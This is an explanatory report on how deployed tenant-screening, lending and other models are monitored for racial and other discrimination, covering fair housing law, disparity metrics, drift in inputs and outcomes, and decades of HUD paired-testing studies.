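# Monitoring Deployed AI Models for Discrimination with Fair Housing Testing Methods

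## What it means to monitor a deployed model for discrimination

Monitoring a deployed model for discrimination means checking, for as long as the model is in use, whether it leaves people of a particular race, sex or other legally protected group worse off than everyone else. These models score rental applicants, approve and price loans, choose who sees housing advertisements and answer apartment seekers' questions. The most relevant statutes in the United States are the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which forbids discrimination in renting, buying and mortgage lending, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids it in all types of credit.

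Suppose a property company screens tenants with a purchased model. The model scores each applicant on their credit file, income and rental history, and the company rents to applicants whose scores clear a cut-off. Before launch, the vendor compared approval rates by race, found them close and approved the model. Two years later, the company still uses it, but rents have risen, people from other neighborhoods have started to apply, and a credit bureau has changed how it records medical debt. If the model now rejected many more Black applicants than it did at launch, it is hard to say who would notice. Applicants learn only their own results, and the leasing office sees only scores and full buildings. The vendor has every score but seldom knows the applicants' race.

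Refused applicants can complain. The *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a coalition of local enforcement groups, counted 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. The drop is poor evidence of fairer housing, because funding cuts temporarily closed some of the groups that take complaints and forced most to reduce services. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) also withheld its data, so the total leaves out complaints to HUD and to the state and local agencies it funds. More than 55 percent of the complaints concerned disability. A tenant knows when a landlord has refused a wheelchair ramp, but hardly anyone knows when their score is 30 points lower than it would have been two years earlier.

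Lawsuits have the same weakness, since somebody has to suspect the score first. The Justice Department's case summary, *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*, describes a suit by two Black renters who paid part of their rent with housing vouchers. They alleged that landlords turned them down because of a score from the screening company SafeRent. The company answered that it only supplied a score and that landlords made the decision. Fortune (2024) reported that the judge refused to dismiss the claims on that ground, and that the settlement stops SafeRent from showing its score in certain cases, including when an applicant uses a voucher, and sets conditions on any new score. The legal fight took several years and still gave nobody an ongoing measurement of how the score treats different groups.

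### Treatment and impact

A protected group is a set of people who share a trait that the law forbids discriminating on. Under the Fair Housing Act, these traits are race, color, religion, sex, disability, national origin and familial status, which means having a child under 18 in the household (HUD, 2026). The credit statute adds others, such as age. The Fair Housing Act does not list voucher use, so the SafeRent plaintiffs based their claim under that Act on race and ethnicity.

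Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. A leasing agent does this by telling a white caller that an apartment is available and an equally qualified Black caller that it is taken. The law does not require proof that the agent felt hostility. A model commits disparate treatment when its inputs include race or a close proxy, a variable that tracks race so closely that it works as a substitute.

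Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, a landlord might refuse anyone named in an eviction filing, even one that a court later dismissed. The rule mentions no protected trait, but if Black renters in that city face such filings far more often than white renters, it excludes them more often. The rule is unlawful if dismissed filings have no bearing on who pays the rent, or if a narrower rule would protect the landlord equally well. A disparity is any measured difference in outcomes between groups, whether lawful or not.

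The federal position on disparate impact is shifting. HUD (2026) proposed in January to drop its disparate-impact regulation and leave the doctrine to the courts, and the change was still a proposal in August. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lenders, has already removed disparate-impact liability from its credit regulation. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Fair Lending Model* that the bureau's rule does not settle what the credit statute forbids, and that courts have consistently read the statute to cover disparate impact.

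Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders test their models. Lenders check for disparate treatment by reviewing a model's input variables one by one for protected traits and close proxies. They check for disparate impact by examining the model's outcomes, usually only for the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans.

A model can pass one of these checks and fail the other, as happened at Upstart, an online lending platform. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that the model's use of applicants' education could harm communities of color, and the groups and Upstart agreed to appoint a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, as independent monitor. In its second public report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021),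 the firm found that the model passed the input check because no variable, on its own, was a meaningful predictor of race or national origin. The model failed the outcome check because the approval rate for Black applicants was less than nine-tenths of the rate for white applicants. When the monitorship ended, Relman Colfax (2024) reported the same results on both checks, and had also identified an alternative model with smaller disparities for Black applicants that would likely have been viable.

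The clean result on inputs deserves some caution. A machine-learning model combines variables in ways nobody specified, and two facts about an applicant that each predict race weakly can predict it well together. The monitor could not test for such combinations and said it could not rule out proxies.

The opposite failure is discrimination that leaves no gap in overall approval rates. In a hypothetical case, a landlord's model subtracts points from families with children who apply for upper-floor apartments and adds points when they apply for the ground floor. Fifty families and 50 equally qualified childless households apply for apartments on the upper floors, and the same numbers apply for the ground floor. The model approves 20 of the families and 40 of the childless households for the upper floors, and 40 of the families and 20 of the childless households for the ground floor. Because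 it approves 60 out of 100 in each group, a comparison of overall approval rates misses the 20 families who were denied an upper-floor apartment because they have children.

### Measuring a disparity

The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose the property company's model approved 260 of 400 white applicants (65 percent) and 122 of 200 Black applicants (61 percent) in its launch quarter. The ratio is 61 divided by 65, or 0.94. Two years later, the model still approves 65 percent of white applicants but only 108 of 200 Black applicants (54 percent). The ratio has fallen to 0.83.

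Chance alone can change these figures. With this many applicants, the 4-point gap at launch is about one standard deviation from zero, which means little, while the 11-point gap is about 2.6. For Upstart, Relman Colfax flagged an approval disparity only if it exceeded two standard deviations and the ratio was below 0.90. By that rule, the tenant model passes at launch and fails two years later. It passes both times under the four-fifths rule of thumb from employment law, which sets the threshold at 0.80. Relman Colfax preferred the stricter threshold because a lender can rebuild an automated model and measure fairly precisely what each change does, whereas an employer can seldom be so confident about a replacement for a hiring test.

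The ratio of approval rates can hide a large gap in refusal rates when a model approves nearly everyone. If a model approves 98 percent of white applicants and 90 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity, but the model refuses Black applicants five times as often.

The standardized mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of all applicants' scores. It suits numerical outcomes, such as interest rates, and scores that somebody combines with other information before deciding. If white applicants to the property company average 660 and Black applicants 632, with a standard deviation of 100, the standardized mean difference is 28/100, or 0.28. Relman Colfax treated anything above 0.30 as large enough to matter, so this model passes by that standard.

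The cut-off determines whether such a gap in scores keeps anyone from getting an apartment. The figures below hold if each group's scores follow a bell curve with the averages just given.

| Cut-off score | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 91% | 0.96 |
| 621 | 65% | 54% | 0.83 |
| 750 | 18% | 12% | 0.65 |

The scores are identical in every row, so a company that raises its cut-off because demand is strong can produce a serious disparity without anyone changing the model. A vendor that monitors only scores will miss it. Upstart's results were somewhat similar, in that the gaps in interest rates and predicted default all fell below 0.30 but the approval ratio for Black applicants failed.

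Neither measure adjusts for differences in income or credit history, and Relman Colfax stated that a disparity of this kind does not by itself show a violation. The firm left out these adjustments deliberately, because controlling for a credit score assumes that the score is the fairest available predictor, and the exercise is meant to find out whether a different one would work as well with less harm. Some lenders use a different standard. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that their institution considers a model low-risk if its predictions do not worsen the gaps already present in historic default rates. That standard compares the model with the past, so a large disparity can remain without any search for an alternative.

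Either measure also requires data on which group each applicant belongs to. Outside mortgage lending, creditors usually have no record of an applicant's race, so the Upstart monitor used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and address. An applicant with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being white gets a weight of one half in each group.

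### Where the methods come from

Paired testing is the oldest of the three traditions relevant to the problem. In a paired test, two people with matching qualifications who differ only in a trait such as race approach the same landlord or agent to see whether they get the same treatment. Oh and Yinger, in a 2015 review of housing discrimination, trace the first such tests in housing to the 1950s, before either statute existed. Fair housing groups took up the method in the 1960s to investigate complaints, and the federal government later used it for national studies. The most recent, in 2012, included 8,047 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) explains, however, that testers cannot legally put false information into a rental or loan application, so their evidence stops at the inquiry stage, just before a screening model is used.

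The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) requires lenders to keep, report and publish data on individual mortgages so that outsiders can check whether a lender's decisions form a discriminatory pattern. Regulators and plaintiffs can use this data to examine thousands of real decisions at once. The Act covers only mortgages, and landlords have no similar duty to publish the outcomes of rental applications.

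Engineers developed monitoring for machine-learning systems to check whether software still works as intended once people depend on it, not to detect discrimination. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the practice to the automated checks that software teams had widely adopted by about 2008. Testing before launch takes place in controlled conditions, and the inputs a system receives afterwards can drift away from those conditions. But a model can keep working as intended, predicting missed rent as well as ever, while the gap between groups widens. Discrimination was only a minor topic at the institute's 2025 workshops, where one participant asked how to tell whether certain groups suffer a disproportionate share of harmful events.

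It is also hard for engineers to check whether a tenant screening system still works as intended. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable correct answers to compare outputs with as a barrier to such checks. This problem is inherent in tenant screening because the company finds out whether the tenants it accepted paid their rent, but never whether the people it refused would have.

### Audit, review and continuous monitoring

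A one-time audit examines one version of a model on one body of data. The vendor's check before launch was an audit, and so was the approval test in the Upstart monitor's second report. That test used applicants from the first quarter of 2021, gave them all the same loan amount and term, and applied the limits of one representative bank. Such an audit can be thorough, and its result holds for that version of the model and those applicants.

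A periodic review repeats the exercise at intervals. The Upstart monitorship came close to this, with four public reports between April 2021 and March 2024. But by the time the monitor, Relman Colfax, had found a less discriminatory alternative that looked workable, Upstart had already updated its model. In its third report, Relman Colfax therefore could not recommend that alternative, and instead urged the company to run the same search on its current model and on every later update.

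Continuous monitoring measures the disparity in live decisions as they accumulate and compares it with a baseline. It also requires someone to act if the difference crosses a set threshold. Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement after deployment. They found that practitioners have not settled how to choose the baseline, where to set the threshold, or how often to check.

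Suppose the Black approval rate at the property company falls evenly from 61 percent to 54 percent over eight quarters while the white rate stays at 65. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate drops below 0.90 in the third quarter. At the end of the first year, a reviewer who tests only the latest quarter finds a ratio of 0.88, but the gap is only 1.8 standard deviations and could be due to chance. Pooling the whole year gives a convincing gap of three standard deviations, but the better early quarters raise the ratio to 0.905. Under a rule that requires both a ratio below 0.90 and a statistically significant gap to fail a model, this one passes either way and runs for another year.

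Frequent testing can produce false alarms. An analyst who tests each week's decisions separately, using the usual threshold that a fair model fails one time in twenty, should expect about five false alarms over two years from a model with no disparity. Continuous monitoring therefore needs sequential tests, which stay valid however often someone checks the data.

Monitoring also requires deciding how much change to tolerate, which lenders already do for accuracy. One participant in Black and colleagues' interviews, who works for an outside firm, described lenders that let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or even 5 percent before they retrain it, and asked why the same lenders refuse to give up any performance to reduce a disparity.

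## How drifting inputs change a model's disparities

Drift is a change after deployment in the inputs a model receives, or in how those inputs relate to outcomes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) defines covariate shift, one kind of drift, as a change in the inputs that leaves the probability of each outcome, given the inputs, the same. This happens when, for example, more people with short credit histories apply to the property company, but a short history carries the same risk of missed rent as it did at launch.

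At other times the relation between inputs and outcomes shifts. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. An influx of young adults changes only the inputs, whereas a new microbe that causes especially severe illness in children changes the risk at a given age. A new local program that guarantees rent would have a similar effect in tenant screening, because applicants with poor credit would miss fewer payments.

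A disparity can also change because the vendor retrains the model on newer data or replaces it. This does not count as drift because the model itself has changed, but a leasing office that sees only scores cannot tell which happened.

Podkopaev and Ramdas advise raising an alarm only when a shift makes the model's errors noticeably worse. A company that applied this advice to overall accuracy alone would miss a widening gap between groups.

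### A falling ratio under an unchanged model

A hypothetical model approves 80 percent of applicants with strong files and 30 percent of those with weak files. It does not use group membership, and it treats identical files identically. The share of strong files stays at 70 percent in Group A but falls from 60 to 40 percent in Group B.

| | Strong files | Approval rate | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
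| Group A, throughout | 70% | 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65% | |
| Group B, at launch | 60% | 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60% | 60/65 = 0.92 |
| Group B, later | 40% | 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50% | 50/65 = 0.77 |

Of every 100 Group B applicants, 20 more now have weak files, and a weak file lowers the chance of approval by 50 percentage points. That means ten fewer approvals, enough to move the ratio of approval rates from comfortably passing the lenient four-fifths rule to failing it.

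The cause could be layoffs at a local employer, or it could be the company's own success in reaching more applicants. If the company advertised in new neighborhoods, and Group B's applications rose from 100 to 250 while its approvals rose from 60 to 125, the group's approval rate would fall from 60% to 50% and the ratio would fall to 0.77.

Some measures would not detect this shift. Suppose that "strong" means "would pay the rent" and "weak" means "would not." The model then approves 80 percent of reliable payers and 30 percent of unreliable ones in both groups, before and after the shift, so comparing error rates would show no change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves more generally that, for a fixed model, if outcome rates change within groups but people with a given outcome have the same mix of inputs as before, some fairness measures stay constant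 while others can change. A landlord would struggle to use the stable measures anyway, since nobody learns whether refused applicants would have paid.

### Splitting the gap

The gap in approval rates was 5 percentage points at launch and is 15 points later. The usual way to divide such a gap is the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists have used since the 1970s to study differences in wages:

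gap = Σ (a − b) × p + Σ b × (p − q)

Each sum runs over the kinds of file. For each kind, *a* and *b* are the shares of Group A's and Group B's applicants with that kind of file, and *p* and *q* are the two groups' approval rates. The first sum is the part of the gap due to applicant mix, and the second is the part due to different treatment within each kind of file. The mix part is 0.1 × 80 − 0.1 × 30, or 5 points, at launch and 0.3 × 80 − 0.3 × 30, or 15 points, later. The treatment part is zero both times because *p* equals *q*, so the mix accounts for the whole 10-point increase.

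Suppose the vendor retrains the model to use postcode. Half of Group B's applicants, with strong and weak files alike, live in a few postcodes where nobody in Group A lives. In those postcodes the model approves 60 percent of strong files and 10 percent of weak ones, and elsewhere it keeps the old rates. Group B's approval rate is now 70 percent for strong files and 20 percent for weak ones, or 40 percent overall. The adverse impact ratio drops to 0.62, and the gap is 25 points. Of those, 15 still come from the mix of strong and weak files, and 10 come from the model treating similar files differently.

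Those 10 points appear only if the description of a file leaves out postcode. An analyst who includes postcode as a legitimate part of the file will find no difference in treatment, because the model would apply the same low rates to anyone from those postcodes. That analyst would then attribute all 25 points to mix, and the arithmetic cannot show which description is right.

As Upstart's monitor, Relman Colfax defined a close proxy as a variable whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected trait. By that standard, postcode is a close proxy for race if it predicts missed rent across the whole pool but hardly at all among applicants of the same race. The monitor found that some of Upstart's variables could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older. It did not find that their value to the model came mainly from their correlation with age, so it did not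 conclude that they were likely proxies for age.

The data may also leave out things the model uses. In the introduction to *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, García and Garriga (2026) attribute at most 30 percent of the gap in denial rates between Black and white mortgage applicants to characteristics in the public records (at most 41 percent in the abstract). They warn that the rest probably includes the effects of credit scores, savings and job stability, which those records omit, as well as possible differences in treatment. A property company that sorts files only into strong and weak could likewise mistake a difference in credit history for a difference in treatment.

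The split between mix and treatment can also depend on which group's approval rates the analyst uses to value the mix. If the retrained model penalized Group B only on strong files, approving 50 percent of the group's strong files and 30 percent of its weak ones, the gap would be 27 points. Using Group A's rates, the analyst would attribute 15 of those points to the mix and 12 to treatment, compared with 6 and 21 using Group B's rates.

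Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion. They broke the difference in death rates between men and women into parts in 139 subsets of intensive-care data. With linear regression, switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets, although only two of those reversals were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With a large pretrained model, switching changed the sign in 76 subsets, and 19 of the reversals were significant. The researchers recommend always reporting the results with each group as the reference.

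To isolate the effect of an update, the vendor can run the old and new models on the same current applicants. In the postcode example, the old model approves 50 percent of Group B and the new one approves 40 percent, so the update lowered Group B's approval rate by ten percentage points, regardless of any change in the applicant mix. This requires the vendor to keep the old version.

A gap between two groups can narrow even as the error rate gets worse for one of them. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compared updated and frozen models that predicted employment from Census records in 29 states. They measured the false-positive rate, the share of people without a job whom the model wrongly classed as employed. When every record counted equally, updating narrowed the gap between Black and white people by 0.69 points. When each record counted for the number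 of people it represented, updating widened the gap by 0.53 points. Updating raised the false-positive rate for Black people under both weightings.

### Disparities that moved after deployment

Mortgage lending is a recent case of inputs shifting while the rules stayed fixed. Lenders look closely at the debt-to-income ratio, the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments. The St. Louis Fed's *Failing the Threshold* (2026) gives the example of a borrower who earns $6,000 a month, already pays $500 a month on debts and wants a $400,000 mortgage. The borrower's ratio is 36 percent at a 3 percent interest rate and nearly 53 percent at a 7 percent rate. García and Garriga found that lenders deny 8 to 10 percent of applications with ratios between 20 and 50 percent, and that the denial rate jumps by 15 to 17 percentage points at 50 percent. This borrower's risk of denial therefore rises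 from about one in ten to about one in four. Across all home-purchase applications, the denial rate rose from 12.2 percent in 2021 to 15.7 percent in 2023. The bank's researchers calculate that higher interest rates can account for all of the increase from 2021 to 2024.

Rising interest rates would likely hurt Black applicants more, because they have higher debt-to-income ratios on average. Early evidence weakly supports this. National Mortgage News' *Racial gap in home-loan denials widened last year as interest rates rose* (2023) reported that the denial rate for Black applicants rose from 15.7 percent in 2021 to 16.4 percent in 2022, while the rate for white applicants rose from 5.6 to 5.8 percent. The gap grew by half a percentage point, and lenders refused Black applicants about 2.8 times as often as white applicants in both years. These figures cover the whole market and only the first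 year of rate increases, so we can infer little from them about any one lender's model.

*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) isolates drift more cleanly, because it studies property tax valuations that stayed fixed while home prices changed. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, revalues each area every three years. It has long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax. In the southern suburbs in 2017, a home that sold for twice as much as another had an assessed value about 27 percent lower in proportion to its price. Prices in the cheapest neighborhoods then rose much faster than elsewhere, and before the next revaluation the gap had shrunk to about 23 percent. (These percentages convert Liu's estimated slopes of −0.46 and −0.38.)

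The county then introduced a machine-learning model one area at a time. In Chicago in 2021, it removed about half of the disparity between cheap and expensive homes. Among homes of equal price, it also appeared to weaken the link between overvaluation and a neighborhood's minority share, though that estimate is less certain. The model made no meaningful difference in the northern suburbs in 2022, where the old values were already fairly accurate, or in the southern suburbs in 2023. In the southern suburbs, the market had already corrected part of the problem. Prices had also stalled in the neighborhoods where they had been rising fastest, so the new values there were too high. Anyone who evaluated the model in only one area would have mistaken the housing market's effects for the model's.

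Liu adds that the law requires checks at fixed intervals or after changes to the system. New York City requires a yearly audit of hiring algorithms, and the European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. The Act also requires providers to collect performance data throughout a system's life, but it does not specify what should trigger a review. An audit triggered only by a modification would have missed the change in Chicago's southern suburbs.

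The longest record comes from medicine. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on surgeries performed in 2013 at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. The models predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and none used race as an input. The researchers then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, in a dataset of 1,739,666 operations. They left one version of each model unchanged and recalibrated another whenever an automatic check found that its predicted risks had drifted from the actual rates for patients overall, which happened two to six times per model.

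The unmodified pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients, so the racial gap widened. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but did not narrow the gap. The unmodified readmission model also got worse over the decade, but its racial gaps stayed stable.

The differences between men and women changed more. All three models started out 9 to 12.5 points more accurate for women, who had fewer complications, and without recalibration the gap widened in all three. Recalibration returned the gap to near its original size for readmission and partway for death, but had no effect on it for pneumonia. The pneumonia model's predicted risks became similarly reliable for the two sexes only because they became less reliable for men.

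The researchers report that these trends are statistically significant at the 1 percent level, but they show the size of the growth only in charts. They call the work exploratory, and they tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests. They also knew the outcome for every patient, an advantage no landlord has. Still, the study is good evidence that maintaining a model's overall performance does not keep its disparities stable.

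In hiring, the clearest evidence is about replacing the model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 large language models whether to call back fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real job postings. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the candidate's name was distinctively Black or white. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, called back candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024, favored candidates with Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap.

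Because the profiles and postings were the same each time, a shift in applicants cannot explain the change. An employer that kept its instructions and moved to each newer model would have seen its disparity reverse and then nearly disappear. The set includes only one model from 2023, so the study cannot establish that models of that period generally favored white names.

### Whether the new disparity is justified

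Evidence of drift can explain the source of a disparity but not whether the disparity is lawful. In the first example, the whole increase came from the mix of applicants, which rules out a difference in treatment among strong files or among weak ones. The model could still have an unlawful disparate impact if refusing most weak files serves no legitimate business need, or if a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need as well. Relman Colfax wrote that, in its experience, credit models often show a significant disparity for at least one protected group, and it treated such a finding as a reason to search for alternatives.

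A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes can remove the justification for a disparity while the disparity stays the same. Suppose that at launch 95 percent of tenants with strong files pay on time, against 80 percent of those with weak files. If the city later starts guaranteeing rent and the rate for weak files rises to 94 percent, the adverse impact ratio stays at 0.77, but the company has little reason to refuse seven in ten applicants with weak files. If the rate stays at 80 percent, the rule is easier to defend. The approval data are identical in both cases. The company can use its payment records to tell them apart, but those records cover only the weak-file applicants it accepted, who may be better payers than those it refused.

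## Paired testing of landlords and real estate agents

Records of past decisions always leave some doubt about whether two applicants who looked alike on file really were alike. A paired test reduces that doubt because researchers supply the applicants. HUD has used the method about once a decade to measure discrimination across the country. Paired tests detect disparate treatment but cannot capture disparate impact, as Ross (2003) points out in *What Is Known about Testing for Discrimination*, because a landlord who applies a harmful rule to both testers treats them identically.

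### How a test works

Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, divide an in-person test into six steps:

1. Researchers choose testers who can play an ordinary homeseeker and have no unusual traits that might affect how an agent treats them.
2. They train the testers to ask about an advertised home and then about anything similar.
3. They draw a random sample of advertised homes, and each home becomes the subject of one test.
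4. They pair a white tester with a minority tester and assign both an income and a household that qualify them for that home.
5. The testers contact the agent separately, a short time apart, and follow the same script. In most studies, chance decides who goes first.
6. Each tester independently fills in a form on what the agent said, offered and showed. A manager usually goes through the form with the tester afterwards.

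Testers' assigned incomes vary with the price of the home. In the national studies, the minority tester always had a slightly higher assigned income than the white tester, so income is a poor explanation for any worse treatment the minority tester received.

Some studies do not tell testers that they have a partner or that the subject is discrimination. In the 1989 and 2000 national studies, researchers told them, because people of different races who train together would guess the purpose anyway. Many minority testers in 1989 also met blatant discrimination and came back upset. One agent saw a Black tester get out of a car, jumped into another car and drove off. In 2000 the researchers prepared testers for such treatment so that they would not overreact and spoil the test.

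A single test can be hard to interpret. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) describes an agent who showed a white tester a two-bedroom and a one-bedroom apartment, then told a Hispanic tester who came to the same office two hours later that nothing was available. The agent may have lied, or other customers may have taken both apartments. A fair housing group that suspected discrimination would send more testers. A national study usually moves on to the next advertisement and relies on thousands of tests to separate bias from chance.

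Research testing and enforcement testing also have different legal uses. Turner and James (2015) explain in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* that courts let testers sue in enforcement cases, but testers in a research study never see the results of their own tests and cannot bring a claim over them. HUD receives the individual results of research tests and may use them only to decide where to test further.

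### Tests in writing

In-person tests are expensive, so many researchers now run correspondence tests, usually by email, in which a name signals the sender's race. The researcher writes several versions of an inquiry and randomly assigns a name to each, so nothing else about the sender differs between the groups on average. Researchers can't randomize race this way in person, because each tester brings their own face, voice and manner.

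A researcher can send each landlord a pair of messages or only one. Two similar messages close together may make a landlord suspicious. Sending only one avoids this, but the study then needs more landlords because it cannot cancel out circumstances that a pair would share, such as the landlord being away that week. A single-message study also cannot show how often an individual landlord favored one person over another.

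In 2009, Hanson and Hawley sent 9,456 emails in 4,728 paired tests across ten American cities. Oh and Yinger, in a corrected table of such studies, report that Black renters in these tests were 4.5 percentage points less likely than white renters to get a reply. The gap was more than 8 points in Boston and Los Angeles and less than 1 point in Atlanta and Dallas, so the average is a poor guide to landlords in any one city. When the emails' writing suggested a higher social class, the gap was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

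Testing by email has a particular problem because the landlord sees some signals, such as the sender's name, before deciding whether to open the message, and may see others only after opening it. A landlord who deletes a message because of the name never learns that the sender has a good job. *Audit experiments of racial discrimination and the importance of symmetry in exposure to cues* proposes either putting every signal where the recipient sees it before opening the message, or putting them all in the body and making sure that nothing visible beforehand gives a reason to discriminate.

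The greater limitation is that most written tests stop at the first reply. An agent who answers everyone politely and then shows Black customers fewer apartments would pass. In the 2012 national study, most of the difference in treatment appeared after the first contact. Black and white renters were about equally likely to get an appointment (a gap of 0.4 percentage points). This seems inconsistent with the email results, but agents in the 2012 study could not always tell a tester's race from a name and voice. Turner and colleagues had coders separately judge how identifiable each tester's race was. Testers whom the coders readily identified as Black or Asian were more likely to be denied an appointment than minority testers who came across as white.

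### Gross and net measures

The gross measure is the share of tests in which the agent favored the white tester, for example by mentioning more apartments. The net measure is that share minus the share in which the agent favored the minority tester.

| Result | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White tester heard about more | 100 | 25% |
| Black tester heard about more | 72 | 18% |
| Both heard about the same number | 228 | 57% |

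The gross measure is 25 percent and the net measure is 7 percent. Which one better estimates discrimination depends on why agents told 72 Black testers about more apartments than their testing partners.

If those 72 results are all due to chance, then chance should also have produced about 72 results favoring white testers. That leaves 28 tests, or 7 percent, in which the agent discriminated, which is the net measure. The gross measure also counts it as discrimination when an apartment happened to be rented between the two visits.

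Suppose that in 40 of the 72 tests the agent deliberately kept white customers away from buildings in mostly Black neighborhoods. Luck then accounts for only 32 tests on each side, and agents discriminated against the Black tester in 68 tests, or 17 percent. The net measure is still 7 percent, because it subtracts the 40 tests with one kind of discrimination from the 68 with the other.

Turner and colleagues gave the gross measure less prominence in 2012 than earlier HUD studies had, because 25 years of analysis strongly suggested that it contained a lot of random variation. Part of the evidence came from a small experiment, in only two metropolitan areas, that sent three testers to each agent. Either a white tester went first and two minority testers followed, or a minority tester went first and two white testers followed. This showed how often agents treated two testers of the same race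 differently, which cannot be racial discrimination. Turner and James report no convincing sign that agents favored minority testers over white testers more often than they favored one same-race tester over the other, so most or all of the minority-favored results were probably due to chance.

There is some evidence on the other side. Pitingolo and Ross (2015), in *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012*, mention an analysis of the 1989 tests that found agents systematically favored white customers on some visits, but on only one of many outcomes. They also note that agents steered customers by race in 2012, but far too rarely to explain the gap between the two measures, which was often 30 to 40 points in tests of home sales. They tentatively conclude that the net measure is the better guide.

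Combining outcomes inflates the gross measure. If chance favors the white tester on any one outcome in 5 percent of tests, and a study checks seven unrelated outcomes, chance alone will favor the white tester on at least one of them in about 30 percent of tests. This may have raised the headline figures from earlier decades. The Institute for Research on Poverty's *Auditing for discrimination*, a review of a 1993 book on testing, reports that Black homeseekers met discrimination in about half of their searches. By comparison, the net measures for individual outcomes in the 1989 national study ran from 4 to 19 percent.

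### The national studies, 1977 to 2012

The 1977 study ran 3,264 tests in 40 metropolitan areas and covered only discrimination against Black homeseekers. The 1989 study ran 3,800 tests in 25 areas and added Hispanic testers. The 2000 study ran 4,600 tests in 23 areas and added Asian and Native American testers. The 2012 study was the largest, with 8,047 tests in 28 areas. HUD reports that 4,838 of these were rental tests and 3,209 were sales tests.

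Oh and Yinger collected the outcomes that all four studies measured. The table gives the percentages for Black testers, with the gross measure first and the net measure second. Every net figure above 1 is statistically significant.

| Outcome | 1977 | 1989 | 2000 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters: only the white tester heard that the advertised unit was available | 30 / 19 | 19 / 7 | 12 / 4 | 5 / 0 |
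| Renters: the white tester saw more units | 27 / 6 | 34 / 19 | 23 / 7 | 18 / 3 |
| Buyers: only the white tester heard that the advertised home was available | 21 / 10 | 10 / 4 | 16 / 1 | 13 / −1 |
| Buyers: the white tester saw more homes | 38 / 10 | 24 / 12 | 43 / 12 | 37 / 9 |

In the bottom row, the gross measure rose from 24 to 43 percent between 1989 and 2000, while the net measure stayed at 12 percent. Anyone using only the gross measure would have reported that discrimination had nearly doubled.

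Agents largely stopped telling Black renters that an available apartment was gone, but over the first 12 years the gap in the number of units shown grew from 6 to 19 points. Turner and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because agents no longer turned Black renters away outright, so more of them got far enough to be offered a shorter list. An organization that tracked only refusals would have seen only the improvement. Steering, which means showing people different neighborhoods according to their race, also increased. The net share of sales tests in which agents recommended homes in whiter areas to the white tester than to the Black tester rose from 4 percent in 2000 to 8 percent in 2012.

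The main 2012 results describe how many fewer homes agents mentioned and showed to minority testers than to equally qualified white testers.

| Testers | Fewer homes mentioned | Fewer homes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Hispanic renters | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Asian renters | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Black homebuyers | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Asian homebuyers | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| Hispanic homebuyers | no significant difference | no significant difference |

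For renters, the differences on any one visit are small. For every five visits, agents mentioned about one fewer apartment to Black renters than to white renters, and they quoted Black renters about $4 a month more. Someone who visits ten buildings would probably not notice these differences, which is one reason Turner and colleagues advise HUD not to rely mainly on complaints.

A difference counts as significant here at the 90 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in ten. That is a fairly loose standard for a study with many outcomes. Oh and Yinger list eight outcomes each for Black renters, Black buyers, Hispanic renters and Hispanic buyers, or 32 results. If agents had treated everyone alike, about three would have been significant by chance, but sixteen were. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the whole pattern, though some of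 these results overlap, since an agent who mentions more homes to one tester will tend to show that tester more.

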